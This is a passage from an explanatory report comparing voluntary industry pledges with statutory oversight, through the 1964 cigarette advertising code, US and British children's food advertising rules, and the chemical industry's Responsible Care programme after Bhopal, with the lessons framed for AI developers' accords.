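# Self-regulatory pledges in place of law: what industries promised, what they did, and what this suggests for AI developers

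## Why industries offer pledges and how to tell whether they were kept

A self-regulatory pledge is a public promise by a firm or an industry to follow rules that no statute imposes. Cigarette makers, chemical companies, investment banks, car manufacturers, food producers and online platforms have all made such promises, often while lawmakers were considering rules of their own. AI developers have made them since 2023, and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. The usual alternative is statutory oversight, which is supervision by a public body with legal power to inspect, issue orders and punish.

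Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, an encyclopedia entry on the law and economics of the subject, arranged regulatory options along two scales. The first runs from rules private to a single firm to rules that need the approval of a minister or an independent public authority. The second is legal force. Binding rules with legal sanctions are the strongest, followed by codes that apply unless a firm can show it met the goal another way, norms that members enforce by ostracism, and standards that a firm may ignore without penalty. People use the word "self-regulation" for nearly all of these, so two people who disagree about whether it works may have different arrangements in mind.

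### Four bargains under one name

For the public, the important difference between pledges is how far they replace the law. A government may withdraw an existing law in return for a promise, but few pledges replace a law entirely. *Voluntary Agreements with Industry*, a review of case studies, found that such agreements usually operate alongside other policy instruments. Firms tend to get partial relief instead. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, left pollution laws in force under its Performance Track programme. It gave firms that agreed to exceed existing requirements a lower priority for routine inspections and lighter reporting duties, according to *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020), a survey of research on regulation.

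A government may instead shelve a law that it has only proposed. In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on energy. It gave up the tax by June after fierce resistance, and later that year it proposed subsidies and voluntary programmes. Lyon (2003), in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, pointed out that such offers have a side effect, because an industry that expects a voluntary programme if a bill fails has more reason to spend money fighting the bill.

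Industries make many of their pledges in areas where no law exists. Morgenstern and Pizer edited case studies of seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan, and their summary, *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, found this to be normal in environmental policy. Most of the programmes cover pollutants that no one has yet regulated and that legislators may be hard to persuade to regulate. The public gives up no existing law in these cases, but it may lose one that would have passed a few years later, though that is very hard to prove.

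A pledge also differs from oversight that a statute delegates to an industry body. A self-regulatory organisation writes rules for its members and enforces them, with or without powers given by law. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an American organisation with such powers, enforced rules for nearly 4,000 securities firms in the mid-2010s, supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. It levied $95.1 million in fines in 2015, according to *Double Deference in Administrative Law*. A stockbroker cannot drop those rules when they become inconvenient, so the success of such a body is weak evidence that a pledge without legal force would succeed.

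### Why an industry offers a pledge

Economists explain most pledges by legislative threat, which is the prospect, as firms see it, that lawmakers will act if the pledge fails. A pledge that removes the threat altogether benefits the industry if it costs less than the law would, multiplied by the law's chance of passing. Suppose a law would cost the industry $10 billion and has a 30% chance of passing. The expected cost is $3 billion, so a pledge that costs $1 billion is worth making. If the pledge only lowers the chance to 10%, it reduces the expected cost by $2 billion instead of $3 billion. If an election cuts the chance from 30% to 5% before any pledge is counted, the expected cost drops to $500 million, and the same pledge costs at least twice what it saves. An industry can therefore stop supporting a pledge that it made in good faith.

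*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this formally. Consumers who want a law must first organise and lobby, which is costly, and firms that restrain themselves enough beforehand can make the campaign not worth mounting. The paper also examines releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation. Firms cut releases as membership rose. The proxy is loose, because conservationists also boycott, sue and complain to newspapers, so the result is better evidence for the power of public pressure in general than for fear of legislation in particular.

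Lyon thought the public was unlikely to lose by this. If the industry's effort falls short, citizens still have the political resources they saved and can press for a law later. This argument assumes that the public can tell an adequate pledge from a weak one, which there is some reason to doubt. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) found in experiments that relatively modest environmental pledges made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. An industry may therefore need to offer much less than a law would require, and it has good reason to get every company to sign.

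The threat of regulation appears to affect how well industries keep their pledges, as well as whether they offer them. McCarthy and Morling scored 161 voluntary schemes for the RSPB's *Using regulation as a last resort* (2015). Of the schemes that ran under a credible threat of regulation or alongside other policies, 34% reached a medium or high score on every measure available, compared with 8% of the rest. The size of the gap deserves some caution, because the RSPB is a British conservation charity that campaigns for environmental regulation and the comparison groups threats with taxes and complementary rules. Morgenstern and Pizer found a weaker pattern, in which stronger incentives brought many more firms into a programme but made little difference to results among those that took part. The energy programmes typically cut energy use or emissions by about 5%, whatever rewards or penalties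 came with them.

Firms also have other motives, such as pressure from investors, customers who will pay more, and the hope of influencing future rules. If these motives are strong enough, they can lead firms to keep a pledge after the threat of regulation has gone.

### Why governments accept

There is a serious case for self-regulation, and Ogus set out its main points. People in a trade know its practices and technical possibilities better than officials do, so they can write workable rules at lower cost. Firms may deal more openly with a body they trust, which matters in a field like advertising, where good conduct is hard to define precisely. An industry body can amend its rules faster than a public regulator because its procedures are less formal. The industry also pays for the system, whereas taxpayers would normally pay for a public agency.

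Pledges also cover activity that law does not. Lyon noted that agencies set up voluntary programmes when they lack statutory authority to do anything stronger. Across borders, there may be no authority at all. Maurer's *The New Self-Governance* described private standards for coffee, tuna, timber and artificial DNA. Almost all of them rely on the buying power of large retailers and manufacturers, which can drop a supplier for breaking the standard even where no foreign inspector would ever visit.

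Each advantage has a drawback. The experts who write the rules work for the firms that the rules restrain, and Ogus cited studies in which professional bodies used their powers to keep out competitors and raise incomes. He also reported that industry bodies in advertising and on commodity exchanges began to enforce their rules aggressively only when they saw a threat of government intervention. The economic model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* implies that the option of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, judged in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* that the economic efficiency of voluntary environmental schemes was "generally low" and their environmental effectiveness often questionable.

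A pledge can nonetheless work better than the law a legislature would actually pass. Glachant shows this in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* with a model of promises that no court can enforce. Such promises can do better than legislation where lobbyists strongly influence the legislature, provided that the polluter and the regulator both care enough about future costs and benefits.

### Why a single firm may break the promise

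Keeping a pledge can benefit an industry as a whole without benefiting each firm in it. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) traced this problem to reputation. Outsiders can seldom tell a careful firm from a careless one, so an accident at one plant damages the whole industry's reputation. Every firm also benefits when that reputation is good, whether or not it helped maintain it. Firms can therefore free ride, enjoying the reputation or legal relief that a collective pledge brings without bearing the cost of keeping it. A firm can do this by not signing, or by signing and then doing very little, which is harder to spot.

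Free riding does not always make a pledge fail. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that must meet a joint emissions target or face a tax, and found that some firms still have an incentive to take part. Lenox suggested that these are typically the large, visible companies with the most to lose if the pledge collapses. The pledge lasts only as long as these few firms tolerate free riding by the others.

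Adverse selection makes matters worse, because firms with poor records gain most from a scheme's good name and so tend to join it. Lenox, who had studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, also drew on a comparison of four trade-association programmes covering more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. In at least one programme the dirtier firms were more likely to join, and in another the cleaner ones were. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who did not comply. Lenox offered expulsion only as a likely explanation, because the comparison covered just four programmes.

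Harsher punishments are mostly unavailable. American antitrust law forbids competitors to organise a boycott of a defector or to raise its prices, and it may forbid fines too. A member that dislikes its punishment can also leave.

Then there is competition. A simple condition brings the pieces together. A firm that weighs only money will keep a pledge when

B + pS ≥ C

where B is the firm's own benefit from keeping it, p the chance that someone notices a breach, S the loss to the firm if they do, and C the cost of keeping it.

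A hypothetical paint maker has promised to stop using a cheap toxic solvent. The substitute costs an extra $10 million a year (C). Keeping the promise is worth $4 million (B), because some customers prefer the cleaner paint and the insurer charges less. A breach has a one in four chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the firm $32 million in lost orders and legal bills. The left side is 4 + (0.25 × 32), or $12 million, which exceeds $10 million, so the firm keeps its word.

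Then a rival goes back to the old solvent and cuts its prices. The paint maker now loses $5 million a year in sales by staying clean, so C rises to $15 million, and each further defection would raise it again for the firms that remain. The paint maker's values and managers have not changed, but the left side is still only $12 million, so the pledge no longer pays. For it to pay again, the chance of detection would have to rise from 25% to about 35%, or the loss from exposure from $32 million to $44 million. The rival's defection may well lower S instead, because a second offender gets less press coverage than the first. If S fell to $20 million, the left side would be $9 million and the firm would break the promise even at the original cost.

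The threat of legislation adds little to S. Suppose a law would cost the paint maker $50 million, and exposure of its breach would make the law four percentage points more likely. That adds $2 million to S. The rest of the damage from the law would fall on competitors, and the paint maker does not count their losses.

The condition is a way of organising evidence, since nobody outside a firm can measure all four quantities. Its central trade-off is standard in the study of deterrence. For example, *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* says that a regulator that detects only half of all oil spill violations should double the penalty. Managers' perceptions of p and S also matter. The same work describes a survey of 233 American companies in which employees generally underestimated how often and how heavily regulators punished other firms.

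### Three tests of a kept promise

Compliance means doing what the pledge says. Additionality is the part of an improvement that would not have happened without the pledge. Harm reduction is separate from both, because a firm can do what it promised, and do it because of the promise, while the harm that prompted the pledge continues.

The EPA's 33/50 programme shows how much the first two can differ. In 1991 the agency began inviting companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 13% of eligible firms joined, and their plans were not binding. Releases reached the 50% target a year early and were down 55% by the end of 1995. But some of the fall came before the programme existed, and an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, was already phasing out two of the chemicals. Estimates of the programme's own effect range from close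 to zero to a 45% cut. Morgenstern and Pizer noted that one study, which left out the two treaty chemicals, even found that participation raised emissions.

In 1995, Germany's national industry federation promised, without any threat of regulation, to cut fuel consumption by up to 20% from 1987 levels by 2005. German industry had already met most of the commitments by 2000. Only the cement industry had records long enough to compare its progress with earlier trends. It had kept its pledge, but its fuel efficiency had improved at about the same rate as over the previous two decades, so the pledge had apparently changed nothing.

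A pledge can also do some good even if the firm breaks it. For example, a firm might promise a 25% cut and achieve 18%, when it would have achieved only 10% without the pledge.

Harm has to be measured directly. Part of the reduction under 33/50 came from firms that shipped chemicals to recyclers, and pounds released are only a rough guide to illness. A study of a compulsory scheme offers a better model. After Los Angeles County required restaurants to display their hygiene grades in the late 1990s, two economists checked hospital records as well as inspection scores, and found that admissions for digestive disorders had fallen by 20% where display was mandatory. Evidence of that quality is rare for pledges. For the great majority of the 161 schemes the RSPB reviewed, any observed change could not be attributed to the scheme itself.

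### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to an advertising code from the 1960s and to an AI accord.

1. What law was set aside? The answer identifies the bargain, and shows how much the public gave up and whether a threat remained.
2. How precise was the promise? No one can catch a breach of a promise to "act responsibly". A number and a date give an outsider something to check.
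3. Who checked? The firm may have reported on itself, or there may have been an external audit, a check by a body outside the firm. The firm sometimes chooses and pays that body, which can weaken the check.
4. What did a breach cost? In Denmark, energy-intensive firms that signed efficiency agreements from 1996 received a rebate of nearly all of a new green tax, and had to repay it in full if they did not follow through. Many pledges carry no penalty beyond embarrassment.
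5. What happened? Compliance, additionality and harm each need a separate answer, and for some cases only the first is available.

S is the loss from a breach, and p depends largely on how precise the pledge is and how well compliance is checked. Bryden and colleagues (2012) reviewed the literature on voluntary agreements and came to much the same list from the practical side: ambitious and clearly defined targets, robust monitoring (ideally with independent verification), and sanctions. They added that some of the most effective agreements are the less voluntary ones, in which firms lose a lot by staying out or failing to comply.

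## Advertising: the 1964 cigarette code and food marketing to children

On paper, the Cigarette Advertising Code of 1964 had the features that reviewers of voluntary agreements recommend. It set specific rules, a well-known outsider enforced them, and a breach could cost a company $100,000. Congress banned cigarette advertising from radio and television six years later anyway. American food companies made a promise about advertising to children in 2006. The body that monitors them reports that they kept it almost completely, but most of the food advertised to children years later was still unhealthy.

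### A code to head off a warning

On 11 January 1964 an advisory committee to the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health official, concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men. A week later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, gave notice that it would require a health warning on every packet and in every advertisement, according to *Actions of the Congress and the Federal Government on Smoking and Health* (Klebe, 1979), a history written for Congress.

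The companies feared the warnings in advertisements most. Members of Congress from tobacco states could hold up a bill, but the FTC could act within months. At the agency's hearings in March, the industry argued that only Congress could make such rules, and its lawyer added that the companies had been working on an advertising code. Nine manufacturers announced the code a few weeks later. Time magazine called it "a clear attempt to forestall, or at least to soften" the FTC's controls. Reassuring worried customers was a weaker motive by then, because shipments had recovered from 29 billion cigarettes in February to 44 billion in April, almost 5% more than a year earlier, according to Time's *Tobacco* report that June.

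*Decision and Aftermath* (Pontius, 1966), a master's thesis on the 1964 cigarette code, reprints the code in full. The code barred cigarette advertising from comics, school and college media, and programmes aimed mainly at people under 21. Smokers in advertisements had to be at least 25 and look it. Athletes and entertainers could not give testimonials, and no advertisement could present smoking as essential to social prominence, success or sexual attraction. A company could make a health claim only if the code's administrator judged the claim medically significant and scientifically supported, or approved an accompanying disclaimer.

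The code did not require a warning. Senator Maurine Neuberger, who had introduced a bill to require one, told a House committee that the omission showed the limits of the industry's ability to regulate itself.

Through their trade association, the companies chose Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, as administrator. Neither he nor his staff could hold a financial interest in a tobacco manufacturer. Every advertisement needed his approval before it ran. After a hearing, he could charge a company up to $100,000 for each violation and make the violation public. The code described these payments as contract damages rather than fines. The companies' lawyers had consulted the Justice Department about the antitrust risk.

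### What the administrator changed

Meyner started out strict. He met the FTC and the Surgeon General before he met the companies, and he told the companies that he would judge an advertisement's overall impression as well as its wording. He ruled out descriptive names for filters, so Viceroy dropped the name "Deep-Weave" for its filter and Philip Morris Multifilter had to change its name. By December 1964 his office was reviewing 30 to 40 items a day. He reported requiring changes to most of the advertisements for more than 150 brands.

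The changes were mostly small. One Camel commercial showed the crew of a weather plane flying through a hurricane and then relaxing with a cigarette in clear air. The approved version kept the same pictures but used a calmer voice-over that described the flight as a day at the office. Advertising staff told Pontius that the new recording cost about $400, at a time when a brand's yearly advertising budget was $1 million to $10 million. Newport's jingle changed from "smokes fresher" to "tastes fresher".

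Testimonials from young people's heroes disappeared, and models looked older. But Pontius, who had worked in advertising, thought that much of the advertising looked the same at a glance before and after the code took effect in January 1965. This was his own impression, and he had no measurement of what viewers noticed. The FTC's chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, reached a similar view in May 1965, writing that the code had "produced no material improvements in cigarette advertising". Dixon was defending his own agency's rule, which gave him a reason to judge the code harshly.

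The code seems to meet the condition set out in the previous section for a firm to keep a pledge. Because advertisements needed Meyner's prior approval, he was very likely to catch forbidden wording, and he could impose a large charge. Pontius, whose account runs to the spring of 1966, mentions no occasion on which he did so. The companies had little reason to defy Meyner, because they lost so little by changing a few words. His enforcement was weakest on the rule that mattered most for young people. He let the manufacturers judge whether a television programme appealed to viewers under 21, and he did not check audience figures.

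### What the companies gained, and how they left

The FTC issued its rule in June 1964 despite the code. The rule required warnings on packets from January 1965 and in advertisements from July. The chairman of the House commerce committee then asked the agency to wait until Congress had considered the matter, and it agreed. At hearings in the spring of 1965, senators from tobacco states argued for a warning on packets alone, saying this would give the industry a chance to show how well its code could work.

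The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act, which President Johnson signed in July 1965, largely gave the cigarette companies what they wanted. It required packets to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", but barred the FTC, the states and local governments from requiring any warning in advertisements until 1969. The National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Tobacco Regulation* reported that the industry had decided to accept a weak label in return for freedom from advertising rules. How much the code contributed is uncertain, because the industry also had powerful allies on the committees and a series of doctors testified on its behalf that the case against smoking was unproven.

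The code began to lose members in 1966. In December 1964 the American Tobacco Company had removed tar and nicotine figures from its Carlton brand to comply with Meyner's reading of the rules. On 25 March 1966 the FTC reversed its policy and announced that factual statements of tar and nicotine would be lawful. Meyner refused to allow them under the code. Within days Lorillard, the maker of Kent, resigned from the code and was reported to be preparing a low-tar campaign. By May, Carlton's figures were back on its packets and in newspaper advertisements. A company with a low-tar brand now had to give up a lawful selling point to keep the pledge, and the $100,000 charge did not deter it from breaking the pledge because it could resign.

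The ban on tar claims that Lorillard abandoned may not have protected anyone. According to an FTC working paper, the average cigarette's nicotine content fell from 2.76 milligrams in 1957 to 1.82 in 1959, while companies were competing openly on tar and nicotine. In 1960 the agency negotiated an industry-wide agreement to stop tar and nicotine claims, and the decline slowed sharply. The health value of these reductions is doubtful, since smokers of later low-tar brands partly compensated for the lower yields, for instance by blocking the air holes in the filter. Still, a company could comply fully with the ban and leave its customers with a more harmful product than open competition would have produced.

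*The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States* (Richards, Tye and Fischer, 1996) reviewed 32 years of cigarette advertising and concluded that companies had regularly violated the main provisions of the 1964 code in letter and spirit. The companies quietly dismantled the code's enforcement arrangements soon after adopting it, and a revised code in 1990 omitted them. Throughout this time, the industry cited the code to lawmakers as evidence that it marketed cigarettes responsibly. The review shows that the code remained politically useful long after enforcement ended, though it cannot show how many fewer young people would have smoked if the companies had obeyed it.

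### From code to broadcast ban

In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, ruled that stations carrying cigarette advertisements must also carry a significant amount of anti-smoking material. In February 1969 it announced that it would propose banning all broadcast cigarette advertising if Congress let the 1965 act expire that summer. *Cigarette Ads Are Banned from Broadcast Media* (Sherman, 2021) describes what followed.

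The House of Representatives first passed a bill that would have kept the agencies from acting for six more years. It did so despite testimony from Warren Braren, who had managed the New York office of a separate code run by the National Association of Broadcasters. Braren said that the association had misled Congress about its efforts to make cigarette advertising less appealing to the young, and that networks and advertising agencies regularly overruled his staff. The House bill provoked a backlash in the Senate.

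In July 1969 the chairman of Philip Morris told senators that the manufacturers would stop advertising on radio and television by September 1970. The manufacturers asked for protection from antitrust suits, because such an agreement among competitors might be illegal. Congress instead passed a ban, which took effect in January 1971.

The companies had reasons to welcome the ban. No manufacturer could safely give up television advertising while its rivals continued, but a law that took them all off the air at once saved them a lot of money and tended to freeze their market shares. It also ended most anti-smoking messages, because stations no longer had to broadcast them for free. Cigarette advertising in magazines more than doubled within a month, and companies put their brand names on televised motor races. Americans smoked 554 billion cigarettes in 1972, 3% more than the year before. Consumption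 might have risen further without the ban, especially as the age group that smoked most was growing. But companies can comply fully with a law, as with a voluntary pledge, without obviously reducing harm.

### Children's food advertising: the rule that Congress stopped

In 1978 the FTC proposed rules on television advertising to children. One option was to ban all advertising aimed at children too young to understand that advertisements are meant to sell them something. The agency also proposed banning advertisements to older children for the sugary foods that did the most damage to teeth, and making advertisers of other sugary foods pay for nutritional messages.

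Food companies, broadcasters and advertisers campaigned hard against the FTC's plan, and the *Washington Post* called the agency a "national nanny". Congress let the FTC's funding lapse briefly in 1980. It then passed a law that withdrew the agency's authority to make rules against unfair advertising to children, which had been the main legal basis for the proposal. The FTC kept its power over deceptive advertising, but that power is of little use against a truthful advertisement for a sugary cereal.

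In 1981 the agency's staff recommended dropping the case. They still thought young children could not judge advertising, but they saw no practical way to protect them from it. They believed only a ban would work, and young children mostly watched programmes that many older people also watched. The same difficulty later limited the industry's own pledge.

For the next 25 years the main check on such advertising was the Children's Advertising Review Unit, an industry body founded in 1974. It looked at whether advertisements misled or pressured children, but said little about whether the food was good for them. *To quell obesity, who should regulate food marketing to children?*, a critique written before an FTC meeting on the subject, listed the unit's funders, including Kellogg, McDonald's, Hershey and General Mills. These firms were among the largest advertisers the unit reviewed, though industry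 funding is normal in self-regulation and does not prove bias.

### The 2006 pledge and the guidelines of 2011

By the mid-2000s, childhood obesity had revived the threat of legislation. In late 2005 the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the government on health, recommended that Congress act if the industry did not voluntarily shift its television advertising to healthier food. In November 2006 ten large companies set up the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative (CFBAI) under the Council of Better Business Bureaus, a business-funded organisation that already ran the review unit. They first promised to devote at least half of their child-directed advertising to healthier foods or healthy lifestyles, and later extended the promise to all such advertising. Some companies, including makers of sweets and soft drinks, promised not to advertise to young children at all.

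Each company initially wrote its own definition of a healthier food. The council's staff published annual reports and checked whether companies followed their definitions. The staff could expel a company or refer it to the FTC, but there was no schedule of fines.

The government then tried to write a common standard. At Congress's request, four federal agencies, including the FTC, drew up nutrition principles for food marketed to children aged 2 to 17, and they published a draft in April 2011. It set limits on saturated fat, added sugar and salt. The principles were voluntary, but the industry strongly opposed them, partly because of their cost and partly because it expected voluntary federal standards to become compulsory. In December 2011 Congress told the agencies to complete a cost-benefit analysis before finishing the principles, and they never issued a final version.

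Three months after the draft appeared, the CFBAI announced uniform nutrition criteria, to take effect at the end of 2013. The timing suggests that the companies tightened their pledge in response to the federal draft, although they had already been discussing common criteria. After Congress stopped the federal guidelines, outsiders no longer had an official standard to judge the industry's against.

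### What changed in the advertisements

The best-known evaluation, by Kunkel, Castonguay and Filer (2015), compared the foods advertised during children's television programmes before the pledge took effect with those advertised in 2013. It used a government scale that classes foods as suitable to eat almost any time, sometimes, or only on special occasions. In 2013, 80.5% of the advertised foods were in the last and least healthy group, and the researchers found no significant improvement since the pledge. They blamed weak nutrition criteria and the many food advertisers who had not joined.

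The study had no comparison group, so it cannot rule out that advertising would have become worse without the pledge. Its three-part scale can also miss improvements, since a company can cut the sugar in a cereal from 12 grams a serving to 9 without moving it to another group. The finding is therefore strong evidence that the CFBAI had not met its declared goal of shifting the mix of advertised foods towards healthy ones, but weaker evidence that recipes had not improved.

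Nutrient measurements from the pledge's early years showed similar results. *Trends in Children’s Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television* found that children aged 2 to 11 still saw more than 4,000 food-related advertisements in 2009. Of the food and drink products in the television advertisements they saw, 84% were high in saturated fat, trans fat, sugar or sodium. For participating companies' advertisements in children's programmes, the figure was 98%. Companies were still phasing in their promises, but the pledge covered these advertisements, so firms outside the scheme cannot explain the 98% figure.

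Comparisons between countries are less informative. *Effectiveness of advertising complaint mechanisms in South Africa* cites a global study in which children in countries with self-regulatory codes saw more unhealthy food advertising than children in countries with no rules. The industry may most need a code in countries that already have a lot of food advertising, so the codes did not necessarily cause the difference.

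### How a company could comply and change little

First, companies set their own definitions of healthy food. *Protecting Children From Harmful Food Marketing* noted that their "better-for-you" criteria allowed high-sugar cereals, some toaster pastries, and a drink with 10% fruit juice and 16 grams of sugar per six-ounce serving. A company could advertise these products to children and still meet the literal terms of its pledge.

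The definition of advertising to children weakened the pledge just as much. The CFBAI covers only media in which children under 12 make up at least a set share of the audience. Companies first chose their own thresholds, then agreed on 35% and later lowered it to 30%. Suppose a cartoon has 400,000 viewers, 240,000 of them under 12 (60%), and a family talent show has 10 million viewers, 2 million of them under 12 (20%). The pledge covers only the cartoon, although the talent show reaches more than eight times as many children.

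Harris, LoDolce and colleagues (2015) reported in *Sweet Promises* that children saw considerably more television advertisements for sweets in 2011 than in 2007, even though participating companies had promised not to advertise sweets in child-directed media. The pledge also left out packaging, many shop displays and food displays in schools, although companies design much of this marketing to attract children. According to *Marketing to Children in Supermarkets*, food and drink companies spent nearly $1 billion in 2009 on marketing aimed directly at children under 12, almost entirely for products of poor nutritional quality.

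C in the earlier condition was low because broad definitions let companies keep the pledge without giving up many sales. They therefore had little reason to break it. High compliance is weak evidence of a pledge's strength when the companies that make it also decide what counts as a breach.

### The industry's reply

The CFBAI's defenders point first to companies' compliance with its rules. Its annual reports record very few breaches, which companies have usually corrected quickly. The reports draw on companies' own submissions as well as the staff's monitoring of advertisements, but independent critics have mostly criticized the rules rather than accused companies of breaking them.

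The defenders also say that the criteria have gradually made food healthier. When the CFBAI announced uniform criteria in 2011, it estimated that about a third of the products then advertised to children would fail them unless companies changed the recipes. It tightened the limits on sugar and sodium again from 2020. This is a fair point, because a small cut in the sugar of a cereal that millions of children eat may do more good than a large change to a product that few of them buy. But companies were also changing recipes for other reasons, including demand from parents and new rules for school food, so not all of any improvement is due to the pledge.

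By 2022 the scheme had grown to 20 companies, according to *Are U.S. food and beverage companies now advertising healthy products to children*, a recent evaluation of the years 2017 to 2021, before and after the tighter criteria. It reports limited evidence worldwide that voluntary food advertising schemes are effective. It also points out that, whatever the nutrition criteria, the American pledge protects only children under 12, whereas the World Health Organization asks governments to protect everyone under 18.

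### Britain's statutory limits

Britain had tried a compulsory rule with a similar weakness. From 2007 its broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, banned advertisements for food high in fat, salt or sugar from children's programmes and from others with an unusually high proportion of child viewers. Adams, Tyrrell and colleagues (2012) compared television advertising before and after the change. Broadcasters almost always obeyed the rule, yet unhealthy food's share of the advertising that children saw stayed about the same. The rule had legal force and a nutrition standard the industry had not written, but its definition of a children's audience still let advertisers move to family programmes.

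The limits that came into force on 5 January 2026 avoid that definition. They ban television advertisements for less healthy food and drink between 5.30am and 9pm, whoever is watching, and paid online advertisements for them at all hours. A product falls under the ban if it belongs to one of 13 categories, such as soft drinks, crisps and breakfast cereals, and fails a government nutrition score. Ofcom holds the statutory powers, and the Advertising Standards Authority, a self-regulatory organisation that the advertising industry funds, handles complaints day to day.

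Industry lobbying influenced this law as well. Parliament passed it in 2022, but governments postponed it more than once, and ministers added an explicit exemption for brand advertising. A burger chain can therefore advertise its name and logo at teatime as long as it does not show an identifiable product that fails the score. Companies with fewer than 250 employees are exempt, and the limits do not cover posters.

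The government predicted, based on a model, that the limits would prevent about 20,000 cases of childhood obesity. The closest measured evidence is from London, where the city's transport authority banned advertisements for unhealthy food across its network in 2019. Yau and colleagues (2022) compared household shopping in London with shopping in the north of England. They estimated that the average London household bought about 1,000 fewer calories a week from such foods than it would have without the ban, a reduction of about 7%. Londoners' purchases of these foods still rose, but by less than expected from the northern trend, so the estimate depends on how closely London would have followed that trend without the ban.

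## The chemical industry after Bhopal

In the 1980s, chemical manufacturers promised to run their plants more cleanly and safely, with each company deciding how much to improve. This promise was broader than the American food companies' advertising pledge, which those companies could keep without changing much because they wrote its definitions themselves. Economists have been able to test the chemical manufacturers' promise better than most, because US law requires both companies that joined the programme and those that did not to report their toxic emissions. Members did not cut those emissions faster than other firms, although the programme may have prevented some serious accidents. Eight companies kept a separate promise, made in 2006, to phase out one family of chemicals by a fixed date.

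### A shared reputation

In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked about twenty tons of a poisonous gas, methyl isocyanate. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham 1994), a study of the chemical industry for an Australian research council, reports that the leak killed at least 3,000 people and injured about 200,000.

The accident also hurt companies with good safety records. Dow Canada had already learned why in the early 1980s, when it measured public opinion at different distances from its plants (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, *Responsible Care*, 2004). People within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, but those farther away judged it by their opinion of the whole industry. In the United States, favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. In one 1990 poll, only the tobacco industry rated lower.

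Canada's chemical trade association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979, which members were free to ignore. Several hesitated to sign it because their lawyers feared that a judge might hold them to it after an accident. After Bhopal the association made signing a condition of membership, and in 1985 the statement became the basis of a full programme called Responsible Care. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted the programme in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. In the late 1990s the US association had about 180 member firms, which made most of the industry's output.

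Large companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Gunningham expected more trouble from small and medium-sized firms, which had less of a reputation to protect and less money to spend.

### What members promised, and who checked

The American programme had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with neighbours, pollution prevention, process safety (preventing fires, explosions and leaks), workers' health, distribution, and the handling of products after sale. They specified the procedures a company should have but not the results it should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reductions" in waste and releases without giving an amount. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, pointed out that a company could meet this requirement by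 using less office paper.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. According to Nash's chapter *Industry Codes of Practice* (National Academies, 2002), only a consultant saw the individual results at first. Members had no deadline until 1996, when the board told them to put every practice in place by the end of 1999.

From 1994, a company could ask for a visit from a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team checked whether the company had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the team's report and decided who could read it. About half the members had gone through a review by mid-2000.

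In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an American consumer organisation, telephoned 192 participating plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. According to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, 58% responded and only 17% of those answered every question, or about one in ten of the plants called.

The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Peer pressure had some force, since some firms reportedly resigned when pressed to do more, but resigning also freed them from the codes.

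America's chemical distributors, who had a separate association and code, were stricter. They made outside audits compulsory and expelled nine companies that refused an on-site review. Nash attributed the difference to commercial pressure. Manufacturers were already auditing distributors and could stop doing business with careless ones, so distributors had a reason to accept a common audit. No customer had comparable power over most manufacturers, though Ford and General Motors had begun to demand environmental certification from their direct suppliers.

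### Environmental law kept growing

Responsible Care did not replace existing law. Congress had passed the main American environmental statutes by 1980, and it added more after Bhopal. A 1986 act required plants to disclose toxic releases and help local authorities plan for emergencies. Amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1990 led to strict technology standards for hazardous air pollutants. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a rule on process safety at plants that handle dangerous chemicals.

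Lenox noted that the American industry association gave avoiding costly government intervention as one reason for Responsible Care. Its Canadian counterpart also wanted to forestall restrictive regulation. Canadian industry officials later credited the programme with making the government more willing to consider voluntary commitments in place of rules on some matters, such as benzene emissions from chemical plants. The Canadian association said that voluntary programmes needed a government willing to regulate. Critics objected that it nevertheless lobbied against proposals to strengthen the government's powers under the Canadian Environmental Protection Act.

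Because there was so much new law, a fall in emissions is weak evidence that the pledge worked. Canadian members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. Moffet and colleagues attributed the reductions partly to legal limits, compulsory reporting and a separate government programme. They thought Responsible Care had helped spread the cuts beyond a few leading firms, but they based this on interviews and did not compare members with companies outside the association.

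### How a disclosure law made a test possible

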